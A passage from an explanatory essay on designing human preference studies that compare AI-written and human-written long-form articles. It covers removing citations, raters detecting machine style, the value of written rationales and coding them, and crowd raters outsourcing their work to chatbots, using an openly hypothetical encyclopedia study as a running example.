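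- **Answer intent.** People on ELI5 want original, simplified explanations, which the researchers' criteria did not cover, and many questions there get only a few low-effort answers.

These are good reasons if a team wants to know how well a system finds and explains facts. They matter less if it wants to judge only the prose, because it then doesn't need raters to check facts and may prefer minimal instructions. The first test also had a weakness. The model made 64 attempts at each answer, and the selector that chose among them was trained to predict raters' preferences from votes collected by the same procedure as the test's votes. The 56% may therefore partly reflect how well the model had adapted to such raters.

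### Removing the citations from one sentence

Suppose one of the articles in the invented encyclopedia study contains this sentence, in which the words "toll records" are a link:

> According to the historian Ruth Hallam, the Averley Canal earned less than half its expected tolls in its first year (Hallam, 1974), although surviving toll records suggest otherwise (Osei, 1998; Brandt, 2006).

The team deletes the two sets of brackets, turns the link into ordinary text and removes the three entries from the reference list. Raters now see:

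> According to the historian Ruth Hallam, the Averley Canal earned less than half its expected tolls in its first year, although surviving toll records suggest otherwise.

Readers can still tell from the sentence that the writer consulted a historian, and perhaps an archive. A stricter team could rewrite it as "The Averley Canal may have earned less than half its expected tolls in its first year." But this version leaves out who made the estimate and why it is in doubt, and raters would be judging the editor's prose as well as the author's. It is usually better to keep the original wording and accept that some signs of research will remain.

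A program that deletes citations can break sentences. Deleting both the name and the year from "Hallam (1974) argues that the canal failed" leaves "argues that the canal failed". The program should keep any name the sentence needs, and someone should read each article afterwards to catch stray punctuation, empty headings and phrases such as "the sources listed below".

### Why both texts need the same treatment

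In WebGPT's second test, the researchers removed citations only from the model's answers, and some Reddit answers kept their links. A rater who saw links in only one answer had a clue to where each came from, and may also have thought the linked answer was better researched. The encyclopedia team should run the same citation-removal program on both articles.

Removing citations from both texts can still harm one more than the other. The human-written sections in *DeepScholar-Bench*, which survey earlier research, cited an average of 23 different references each, and none was longer than 1,000 words, so they averaged at least one reference for every 43 words or so. Without its citations, a sentence such as "Several groups have since extended this method" no longer tells readers which groups, whereas an article with six footnotes would hardly change. If the human articles depend more on their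 citations than the model's do, removing them could raise the model's win rate even if its prose is no better.

The team can look for this problem by counting the markers it deletes from each text and checking whether texts with more deletions also lost more votes. A correlation wouldn't prove that the deletions caused the losses, but it would be a reason to look at those pairs again.

Instead of deleting citations, researchers can have the text written without them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) switched off inline citations when they compared a model with and without web search on a general chatbot site. Across 544 votes, the model won 26% with search and 28% without it, and the rest were ties. The encyclopedia team could likewise ask both the model and human writers for articles without citations, so that neither builds sentences around markers that will later be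 removed. This isn't possible with existing articles.

A team can also keep the citations but make them look alike. For *SciArena*, a site where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same retrieved material and put their answers into a consistent plain-text format. Lv and colleagues also kept citations, and told raters to check whether each one was relevant and supported the claim beside it. Both approaches suit research reports, where good sourcing is part of the job, but a long row of citations can still impress a rater who doesn't check them.

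### Do citations sway readers?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people on Prolific to type ten questions each into a website and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT answered each question in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five, and randomized whether the citations were relevant or came from other people's questions.

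Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers more when the citations were relevant. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Of the 1,976 answers with citations, participants checked only 193, or about 10%, and holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check.

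Ding and colleagues assigned citations at random, so their results are good evidence that citations themselves increase trust. But participants saw one short answer at a time, and someone can trust an answer without thinking it is well written.

Evidence from choices between two texts is less direct because nobody assigned the citations at random. Miroyan and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes by the public on pairs of chatbot answers with web sources, and answers with more citations tended to win. An answer one step higher on the researchers' normalised scale of citation count would be expected to beat an otherwise evenly matched answer 55% of the time. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

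Responses that linked to technology sites and community blogs tended to get slightly more votes, and those that linked to Wikipedia slightly fewer. A phrase such as "according to Wikipedia" could therefore still affect votes after the link is removed.

On SciArena, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that answers with supporting citations tended to get more votes (coefficient 0.155) and those with irrelevant or contradictory citations tended to get fewer (−0.154). The number of citations mattered little (0.039, equivalent to moving an even contest from 50% to 51%). The 102 initial raters were researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. They may be better than general readers at judging citations in their own field, or more inclined to check them. The encyclopedia study uses general readers, so it has more reason to remove citations than a study of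 specialists.

### More sources, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked at 12,249 SciArena comparisons in more detail. They separated the number of citations in an answer from their diversity, which measures how evenly the citations are spread over different sources. The formula is:

diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over all the answer's sources. Eight citations have a diversity of 0 if they all go to the same source, 1 if they are split evenly between two sources, and 3 if they go to eight different sources.

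The researchers then estimated how each feature related to the votes, holding constant the other features, the answers' length, how much unique content they had and which models wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in the difference in diversity raised an answer's estimated chance of being chosen by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the difference in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points.

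These results are compatible because an answer can add citations without adding sources. An answer that cites eight sources once each has the same diversity as one that cites each of them three times, but the second has 24 citations instead of eight. With diversity held constant, a higher citation count will often mean more repetition. Raters may have liked a broad range of sources but found repeated markers tiresome to read around.

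This may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found a small positive effect of citation count on the same site. Answers with more citations often cite more distinct sources too, so an analysis that doesn't separate the two can mistake an effect of source variety for an effect of citation count. The two analyses also used different selections of votes and different statistical controls.

Hou and colleagues found the same directions in a second dataset, ResearchQA, with 11.7 points more for diversity and 6.5 fewer for count, though the dataset had only 169 usable comparisons. Raters there also penalised answers whose citation markers didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 points for each standard deviation. Deleting the reference list but leaving the markers in place would create this mismatch.

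Raters in both datasets could open the cited sources, so some raters may have been rewarding good evidence. The researchers stress that their results are correlations. Citations can help or hurt a text, so removing them for a study of prose won't always lower the win rate of the text that had more.

### Why heavily cited answers might win anyway

*OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a set of AI tools for research, reports the opposite about citation count. PhD students and faculty members compared literature reviews on its voting site, ScienceArena (a separate project from SciArena). Reviews with more citations consistently did better, even when they discussed each source only briefly, while more selective reviews often lost. *OmniScientist* calls this a visual bias, in which a page full of references looks scholarly.

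However, it does not give the size of the effect or adjust for length or for which system wrote each review. The pattern could therefore come from confounding, in which a third factor affects both the number of citations and the votes. Suppose a strong system competes with a weak one in 100 pairs. Raters ignore citations, and the strong system wins 70 of the pairs because it explains things better. It also uses more citations in 80 of the pairs.

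In those 80 pairs, the more heavily cited review wins 56 times. In the other 20, the weak system has more citations and wins six times. The more heavily cited review therefore wins 62 times out of 100, even though citations influenced nobody's choice. Comparing reviews from the same pair of systems would remove this misleading pattern, and Hou and colleagues allowed for such differences between models in their analysis.

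Differences between the tasks may also explain some of the disagreement. In one example from *OmniScientist*, the losing review cites only five works. That is too few for a literature review, so raters who marked it down may have been right. On SciArena, both models worked from the same retrieved material, so one answer was less likely to miss most of the field.

Statistical adjustment can also hide a real effect. If good sources give a writer more to say, holding content constant removes part of their benefit. An experiment would give clearer evidence than another analysis of votes. The researchers could show one review to some raters with all its citation markers and to others with half of them, then compare how often raters prefer each version to the same competing text.

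### What raters can no longer check

Without citations, raters can't look up the source of a surprising claim or spot an invented reference. That is acceptable in a study of prose, but some studies have removed citations and still asked raters about accuracy.

*WebGLM* (2023) tested another question-answering system on 200 questions. The researchers removed the citation marks from four systems' answers "for fairness", added a human answer and asked raters to rank all five. The new system beat the human answer 43% of the time, and the largest version of WebGPT beat it 45% of the time. Raters were supposed to consider correctness and truthfulness as well as informativeness, but without citations, a rater who didn't already know the subject would have had to look everything up or judge by how convincing each answer sounded. A team can avoid this problem by asking about accuracy only when raters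 can see the evidence.

### Judging prose first and support second

Researchers can evaluate prose and sourcing separately in two stages. First, raters read the articles without citations and choose the better written one. Then other people read the full articles and check whether the sources support the claims. If the same people do both, they must submit their choice about the prose before they see any citations, because finding an invented source may lower their opinion of the writing.

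The experts who ranked research reports for Hwang and colleagues did something close to the second stage. They picked five to eight central claims from each report and judged whether the citations supported each claim fully, partially or not at all. They also counted the relevant citations. Unlike in the two-stage design, they could see the citations when they ranked the reports' overall quality.

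Checking whether citations support a report's claims takes time. The experts took 90 minutes to judge three reports, instead of 45 to 50, when they also judged separate qualities. If checking citations took all of that extra time, it would take 13 to 15 minutes a report. The encyclopedia team has 200 articles, so checking each one once would take up to 50 hours and cost up to $750 at $15 an hour. People who can understand specialist sources will probably charge more.

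The second stage can also be partly automated. *DeepScholar-Bench* uses a language model to calculate two scores. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence. Claim coverage is the share of sentences in which every claim is supported by sources cited in that sentence or an adjacent one. The system that wins the first stage may not win the second. In the benchmark's 2025 results, OpenAI's Deep Research did comparatively well at bringing together the key facts, but a simpler system scored up to 6.3 times higher on verifiability.

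The team should report the two results separately, because there is no neutral way to combine them into one score. For example, it might report that readers preferred the model's prose 58% of the time, and that sources supported 70% of the model's central claims and 90% of those in the human articles. The design also can't show which article a reader would choose after weighing the prose against the sources. A team that needs to know this, perhaps to choose a research tool, should show raters the full articles and give them time to check the sources, as in WebGPT's first test.

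### Style still gives the machine away

Removing citations and names only partly blinds raters, because they may still recognise a machine by its style. Lv and colleagues stripped model identifiers from their reports to keep raters from recognising a favourite system, but a regular user of a chatbot may still recognise its usual phrasing and layout.

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) describes a test of how much style reveals about who wrote a text. One reader saw 120 introductions to research papers, one at a time, and judged whether a person or Claude had written each. The reader had studied a guide to how such introductions usually build their argument and a summary of how human and machine versions tend to differ. The reader was right 108 times (90%), mistaking six machine texts for human and six human texts for machine.

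A single well-prepared reader can't show how often ordinary raters would succeed. But machine-written text should be easier to recognise in a pairwise comparison, because the rater only has to decide which of the two texts sounds more like a machine wrote it. In the standard statistical model of such judgements, someone who is right 90% of the time with single texts would be right about 96% of the time with pairs.

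Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tried not to give readers this advantage. Five people recruited on Upwork labelled articles in batches of 60, at 8 to 12 an hour. Each judged both human and machine articles, but the researchers hid the titles, shuffled the order and did not reveal that the articles came in pairs. People who often used ChatGPT for writing were still accurate, unlike Clark and colleagues' crowd workers in 2021. As more people use chatbots at work, a random sample of raters will probably include more who recognise chatbot prose.

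Recognition distorts a result only if it changes votes. Suppose 30% of raters recognise the model's article and always vote against it on principle, while the other 70% prefer it 58% of the time. The model's win rate falls to 41%. If the same 30% recognise the article but judge it on its merits, recognition doesn't affect the win rate.

### Did detectability cost the machine votes?

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure this with detection software called Pangram. It classified 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Pangram never misclassified a human excerpt. They then tested whether an excerpt's detection score predicted readers' choices.

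When trained writers judged prompted excerpts, moving from the lowest score to the highest divided the odds of choosing an excerpt by 6.3 for style and by about 7.5 for quality. General readers showed no such penalty. After fine-tuning, the penalty largely disappeared among trained writers too.

The detector analysis largely repeats the finding that trained writers preferred the human excerpts, and it can't show whether they did so because the others sounded like a machine or because they were worse. The detector gave nearly all the prompted excerpts high scores and the human ones low scores, so its score was almost a copy of the label "human" or "machine". The odds ratios match too. Dividing the odds by 7.5 is the same as multiplying them by 0.13, which is the odds ratio reported for trained writers' judgements of quality. The figure for style, 0.16, also matches.

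The researchers measured features of the prose to look for what explained the link between detection scores and trained writers' choices. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link, and three features together accounted for 25.4%. A reader can dislike a cliché without suspecting that a machine wrote it, so even this part of the link may not depend on readers recognizing machine writing.

The encyclopedia team can get more direct evidence by asking raters, after their last pair, which articles they think a machine wrote and how sure they are. Asking earlier would lead raters to try to guess who wrote each article while they are judging it. If most raters guess correctly, the study wasn't blind in practice, and the team should say so. The team can also compare the votes of raters who guessed correctly with those of raters who didn't, but it should interpret the result cautiously because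 raters who believe that people write better may label whichever article they liked less as machine-written.

### Telling raters who wrote what

A study can also tell readers which text a machine wrote, to find out what they would choose if they knew. Chakrabarty and colleagues discuss disclosure because a court might allow AI companies to train on copyrighted books only if they label the output. The assumption is that informed readers would be less likely to choose it. Their readers all judged blind, so their results can't test that assumption, and they call for a separate experiment. They add that even if labels made readers like machine-written books less, people might still buy them if the price were low enough.

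If the model's win rate fell from 58% without labels to 48% with true ones, the team would know that labels matter, but not whether raters reacted to the word "AI" itself or read the articles more critically because of it. To help find out, a third group could see the labels swapped. If a machine label lowers the log-odds of choosing an article by 0.4 whatever the article contains, swapping the labels would raise the model's win rate from 58% to 67%. A smaller rise would suggest that the label's effect depends on the text, perhaps because raters don't believe a human label on machine prose. Swapped labels deceive raters, so the team would have to tell them the truth afterwards.

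## What do written rationales add?

A click doesn't show how carefully a rater read, so many studies also require a written rationale. Knowing they will have to explain their choice can make raters read more carefully. The rationales can also expose raters who didn't read, show why raters chose as they did, and supply training data for a model.

A rationale may serve one of these purposes but not another. A rater who writes "the second one flowed better" may have read every word, but researchers learn almost nothing about the prose from that comment.

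Chakrabarty and colleagues required readers to explain every choice in two or three sentences, with evidence from the excerpts, for two reasons. First, two readers may disagree because they value different things, because they understood the question differently or because the excerpts were nearly equal, and without written reasons all of this looks like random error. Second, the general readers' explanations could help identify anyone choosing at random. The researchers flagged readers for possible exclusion if their reasons were generic, off topic or at odds with their choice.

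### Copied excerpts and better judgements

The clearest evidence that rationales improve judgements comes from web search. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues) summarises a 2016 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers rated how relevant a web page was to a search topic such as "dogs for adoption". Some workers gave only a rating. Others also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In a third version, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt, and four reviewers then confirmed or changed the rating.

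The researchers collected five judgements per page for 700 pages in each of three versions, or 10,500 in total. They compared these with those of official assessors from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account.

| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt | Rating and excerpt, then review |
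|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judgement | 65% | 80% | 85% (with one reviewer) |
| Accuracy of five judgements combined | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The rise from 65% to 80% came just from asking for excerpts, since the researchers calculated it without using what the excerpts contained. The agreement of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because all the reviewers of a page had seen the same first answer. Still, the reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced none of their own.

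The excerpts also seemed to add almost no cost or working time. Workers earned 5 cents a judgement in every version, and three judgements with excerpts (15 cents) came close to 90% accuracy, better than five without (25 cents). Workers who completed at least 20 tasks eventually took 29 seconds per task with an excerpt and 27 without.

But only 8% of workers completed that many, though they made about half of the judgements. Even these workers were much slower on their early tasks, and they sped up more gradually when they had to find an excerpt. The pay was the same, so they weren't paid for the extra time. Each rater in the invented encyclopedia study judges four long pairs, so nobody would get past the slow early stage.

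It is also unclear how the excerpts raised accuracy. Careless workers may have started to read, or they may have seen the extra work and left. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have avoided or abandoned the task. Either change would increase the share of judgements that came from careful workers. If careful workers are right 85% of the time and careless ones 50%, that share would be about 43% at an overall accuracy of 65% and about 86% at an accuracy of 80%.

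If requiring written rationales drives away raters who dislike writing, the win rate reflects the preferences of people who like it. This matters a lot in a study of preference but hardly at all in web search, where researchers want correct answers from whoever will give them.

### From web pages to prose

The researchers could measure whether rationales helped because relevance to a search has something close to a right answer. There is no comparable answer to which of two articles is better written. A study of prose could test whether rationales make raters repeat their choices more consistently a few weeks later, or remember more of what they read, but it couldn't test whether raters choose correctly.

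Copied excerpts also justify some judgements better than others. One sentence about adopting a dog can show that a page is relevant, but no single sentence can show that a whole page is irrelevant. Some workers who had to justify a "not relevant" rating wrote "N/A". Raters of long articles would have the same difficulty. They can quote a clumsy metaphor, but an excerpt of two or three sentences can't show that an article repeats itself or puts its sections in a confusing order.

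Free-text reasons can cover such faults, but the evidence that they help is weaker. Alonso found in 2009, according to Kutlu and colleagues, that when free-text feedback was compulsory, many workers submitted unhelpful text that was hard to filter out. Chang and colleagues found in 2017 that asking for written justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) improved accuracy by having workers justify an answer and then reconsider it after reading an opposing argument, but this took so much longer that spending the same money on more judgements worked better.

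Kutlu and colleagues chose excerpts partly because a program can confirm that a passage appears on the page and compare the passages that different workers picked. When the researchers discarded judgements whose excerpts had little in common with anyone else's, the accuracy of five combined judgements rose from 92% to 96%. A 2018 follow-up study found that the same filter lowered accuracy, so the gain may not be reliable. The filter would be a bad idea for judging prose anyway, because a reader who notices something nobody else did may be the most attentive one.

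The encyclopedia team could combine the two forms by asking each rater to highlight one passage in each article and then explain the choice in their own words. The highlights would show that the rater had opened both articles, and the explanation could cover the articles' structure.

### When a bad reason costs a vote

When a rationale contradicts a choice, sometimes the rater has simply chosen the wrong option by accident. One worker in the web-search experiment marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to adopting a dog, then copied a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer concluded that the rating was an accident. A rater could similarly confuse Article A with Article B, and nobody would notice without a rationale.

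Clicking the wrong article by mistake barely changes the win rate. If 5% of raters do it, a true win rate of 58% becomes 57.2%. It makes sense to ask these raters to confirm their choice instead of discarding all their work.

Excluding raters for giving generic reasons is riskier. Suppose raters who prefer the model's article tend to like its smoothness, which is hard to illustrate with a quotation, while those who prefer the human article can point to a memorable detail. The team flags 20% of the rationales for the model's article as generic, but only 10% of those for the human one. Excluding these raters leaves 139 of the 174 votes for the model and 113 of the 126 for the human author. The model's win rate drops from 58% to 55% because the raters who preferred it had more trouble explaining why.

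The team can reduce this risk by writing the exclusion rules before it sees any votes and having them applied by someone who doesn't know which article the model wrote. It should also report the win rate with and without the excluded raters.

A simple way to test whether a rationale is generic is to hide every mention of "Article A" and "Article B" and ask a colleague who has read both to fill in the blanks. The articles could fit in either order in "___ was clearer and more interesting than ___", but probably only one fits "___ never explains why the canal company failed". In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) gave language models a similar task, but to test whether the models understood the reasons rather than to catch careless raters.

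### Do people know why they chose?

Even a detailed, sincere rationale may be wrong. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

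A rater who favours the right-hand article because of its position will probably praise its clarity or its opening paragraph, and may believe that was the reason, so reading 300 rationales won't reveal an order effect.

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they defended a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

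The result with faces suggests a small change to the questionnaire, although someone who has just read two articles should be harder to fool than someone who glanced at two faces. If a page reads "You chose Article B. Why?", a rater who clicked B by mistake may start looking for B's merits and write a rationale that hides the mistake. It is safer to ask "Which article did you prefer, and why?"

Giving reasons may also change the choice. In 1991 Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked the jams before rating them. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for the students who hadn't analysed their reasons. The researchers thought that people who gave reasons focused on qualities that were easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and adjusted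 their liking to match.

Raters comparing articles can easily mention headings, length and factual detail, but rhythm is harder to describe. Requiring rationales might therefore lead them to favor the article with more of the qualities that are easy to name. The size of this effect for long articles is unknown. A researcher could measure it by requiring rationales from a randomly chosen half of a large group of raters and comparing the win rates from the two halves.

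Having raters choose before they write only partly prevents the rationale from influencing the choice. After the first pair, raters know they will have to explain themselves and may start collecting reasons as they read. The team could leave every choice unaffected by asking for a rationale only after the last pair, without warning. But then raters would lose a reason to read carefully, since they wouldn't expect to explain their choices.

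### When having to explain helps

One reply to the psychologists' objection comes from research on accountability. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that people think harder and more self-critically when they expect to justify a judgement, but only under certain conditions. Before they form an opinion, they must know that they will have to justify it to someone whose own view they don't know. That person should be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about accuracy and how the judgement was reached than about which conclusion was reached.

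People who have to explain their judgments tend to adopt their audience's view if they know it. If they learn only after committing to an answer that they must explain it, they tend to defend it. Accountability also does little for people who lack the knowledge to judge well, and it can make some errors worse. For instance, people may give weight to irrelevant details because they feel they should use everything in front of them. A rater who has to write something about a good article may put too much weight on its one typing error.

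A crowd study can meet most of these conditions by telling raters at the start that a researcher will read their reasons, that no choice is wrong, and that what matters is reading both articles. The instructions should not mention models or what the team expects to find. The hardest condition to meet is convincing raters that someone will read their reasons, because people who have typed hundreds of explanations into online forms without a reply may reasonably assume that nobody does. Replying to a few rationales after the first pair to ask what the rater meant would probably do more to convince them than a stern warning.

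The jam experiment and the accountability research conflict less than they seem to. Accountability mainly corrects errors of inattention, which are common when people skim 3,000 words. The students tasting jam needed only to know what they liked, not to pay more attention. Comparing long-form writing takes both attention and taste, so written rationales probably make raters read more carefully but may also distort their taste somewhat. The more careful reading likely outweighs the distortion for 1,500-word articles, which raters are strongly tempted to skim, but it may not for a pair of short poems.

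### Turning reasons into categories

To learn anything from hundreds of rationales, researchers sort them into categories, which they call coding. Suppose Article A explains in plain terms why the invented Averley Canal went bankrupt, while Article B sets out its toll income year by year. Three raters write:

| Rater | Choice | Reason | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "B buried me in toll figures. A kept it simple." | Detail: B has too much |
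| 2 | A | "A went deeper. B gave numbers but never said why the company failed." | Detail: B has too little |
| 3 | B | "B was more thorough, and I could check the story against the tolls." | Detail: B has more, which is good |

Raters 1 and 2 both voted for A, but one wanted less detail and the other wanted more. Raters 1 and 3 agree about what the articles are like and disagree only about whether that is good. Counting votes shows only that A won two to one. Counting topics would add that all three raters mentioned detail, which does little to explain their votes. The code for each comment has to record which article the rater meant and whether the comment was praise or criticism.

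Such codes can also help predict how raters would respond to changes in the articles. If the author of A added a long analysis of the canal's finances, Rater 2 would probably be pleased, but Rater 1 might switch to B.

Usually two people read a sample of rationales, agree on a list of codes and then code everything separately. Xu and Malkin (2026) did this with answers to an open-ended question in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of how survey participants use chatbots. The two coders reached an agreement of 0.65, then discussed their differences and settled all of them. The 0.65 is more informative than the final 100% because it shows how clear the categories were.

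A language model can do most of the coding of rationales if people check a sample. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used one to classify conversations with ChatGPT. They compared its labels with human labels for 100 submissions and found kappas between 0.76 and 0.88. Tone and irony in a rationale may be harder to classify than the topic of a conversation, so each team needs its own check.

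Coding the rationales could also settle some guesses about taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that general readers attended to surface features. Part of their evidence was that the correlation between judgements of quality and style fell from 0.64 for prompted models to 0.39 for fine-tuned ones among trained writers, but only from 0.52 to 0.45 among general readers. Counting how often each group's rationales mention grammar or flow would test this more directly, though the instructions would make the counts harder to interpret. Readers judging quality had to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, so some who wrote that an excerpt "flowed" may have been repeating the question.

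The trained writers' reasons were sometimes very specific. For one pair, two of the three objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti, and two picked out the same line about a tarot card. This overlap is good evidence that the writers read closely, but somewhat weaker evidence that these details decided their votes.

### What experts and crowd workers wrote

Xu and colleagues ran the most informative study of why people prefer one long answer to another. After a paid pilot with 35 people, they hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. For each of 140 pairs, one to three experts chose the better answer, said whether the decision was difficult and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and earned $3.25 for it, or $6.50 to $13 an hour.

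In 75 of the pairs, one answer was by a person and the other by a 2022 version of GPT-3. On average across the fields, experts preferred the model's answer 62% of the time, but the average conceals a large range. The model won 90% of comparisons in economics and in law, and 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer. (Today's models write far better, so the reasons are now more interesting than the scores.)

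The researchers then coded 50 of the experts' justifications, and 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, using nine categories. They also marked which factors had decided the choice, which is useful because raters often mention a flaw in the answer they prefer.

Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and crowd workers six times. Crowd workers were much more likely than experts to base their choice on conciseness or specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups, who cited it equally often.

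Xu and colleagues conclude that experts judge accuracy better and that non-experts focus on surface qualities. The first conclusion is plausible, since a biologist can spot a false claim about blood clots that a layperson would miss. But the questionnaire also asked the experts to compare the answers, where relevant, on a list of points that included factual errors and whether the answer covered every part of the question. Conciseness and specificity were not on the list. The experts therefore wrote more about the listed points and less about others, which could explain part of the difference.

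Length may explain more of the difference between the two groups' justifications. The experts' averaged 174 words and the crowd workers' averaged 46, and the crowd workers could also leave the box empty. People who write more will mention more things. The two groups also judged different questions and models, so a fairer comparison would give both groups the same pairs and the same blank box.

Even experts in one field often disagreed, with kappas from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Their written reasons suggest that they weighed qualities differently. One expert chose an explanation of inflation because it was concise and a newcomer could follow it, while acknowledging that it left things out. A colleague who put completeness first could have seen the same strengths and weaknesses and chosen the other answer. Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement is not a failure by either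 expert, and that researchers should ask about separate qualities instead of one overall preference. A team that wants to know which article readers would choose still needs the overall vote, but by reading the reasons it can avoid mistaking different priorities for carelessness.

### Reasons written by a chatbot

Writing the required explanation is the most tedious part of the task, and a chatbot can do it in seconds. A rater who pastes both articles into a chatbot to get an explanation can also have it choose between them. Requiring explanations is meant to catch raters who don't read the articles, but it may tempt some raters to stop reading them.

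Early estimates of how often crowd workers used language models were alarming. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained their own detector, because a commercial one had detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. The sample was tiny, and the confidence interval around the higher figure ran from 31% to 61%.

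A month later, most of the same team repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tried to discourage this among another 720 people. Asking people not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy, reduced the estimate from 28% to 16%. When asked afterwards, only 11 of 31 people whom the strictest checks had caught admitted using one.

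Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so these figures may be a poor guide to other work. Xu and Malkin ran an ordinary survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, with 250 participants. They suspected fewer than 10% of people on Prolific of using a model for at least one written answer, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had done so. According to *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform said in another study that they had used a model for open-ended questions.

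Sehgal and colleagues had better evidence because they could see what people typed into ChatGPT. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they used it in only 1% of submissions. Of these, 64% came from 21 people, who averaged more than 200 each.

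The 1% figure may be too low for a study of long articles. It excludes other chatbots, which three-quarters of the workers also used more than once a month, and it covers all kinds of tasks. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and reading 12,000 words for a good wage is both. Limiting each rater to four pairs at least prevents a few heavy chatbot users from supplying a large share of the votes.

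### What a detector misses

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every rationale through Pangram, the AI detector they also used on the excerpts, and excluded anyone who had used AI to write one. This should catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. It won't catch someone who asks a chatbot which article is better, selects its choice and then writes the rationale themselves.

Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text, but in Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or other subjective responses. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for which the instructions were known to forbid AI.

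Using a detector can also exclude honest raters. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human excerpts, but its true error rate could still be as high as 2%, and two or three sentences give it less text to analyze than 450 words. If it wrongly flags 1% of human rationales and one flag is enough for exclusion, an honest rater has a 4% chance of being excluded after writing four rationales and a 17% chance after writing 18. Second-language readers who use a chatbot only to tidy their English would be at greater risk, even though their preferences are their own.

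Recording raters' behaviour may be a better way to detect chatbot use than judging the text. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of chatbot use, and they recommend recording keystrokes with participants' consent. The encyclopedia team could log when someone copies an article, leaves the page for a while and comes back to vote. It should then give raters a highlighting tool for marking quotations, so that honest raters have no reason to copy anything.

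Blocking copying is less attractive, because it also removes the clue that copying provides. Blocking lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk in Xu and Malkin's study, and a determined rater can still photograph the screen. Politely asking raters not to use AI is free, and none of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked appeared to use it. That could be luck, because so few participants used AI to begin with.

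Looking at everything a rater wrote also helps detect AI use. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* reports that AI use leaves patterns across a respondent's full set of answers, so four rationales with the same length and structure are more suspicious than one polished sentence.

### Rationales as training data

Researchers first collected rationales of this kind to train computer programs. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues had people label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that justified the label. The highlights help narrow down which of a review's several hundred words mattered, which the label alone doesn't show. Kutlu and colleagues note that highlighting doubled the time each review took in that study.

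A preference between two articles has the same problem on a larger scale, since raters cast a single vote on 3,000 words. A rationale could help a model identify the paragraph that lost the vote. But free text is harder to learn from than a highlighted phrase, and if a rater used a chatbot to write the rationale, the new model would learn an older model's opinions. Raters may also be sincerely mistaken about their reasons. If they chose an article because of its rhythm or the order in which it was shown, but credited its clear headings, a model trained on their explanations would learn to write more headings.

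## What still sways raters when these controls are in place?

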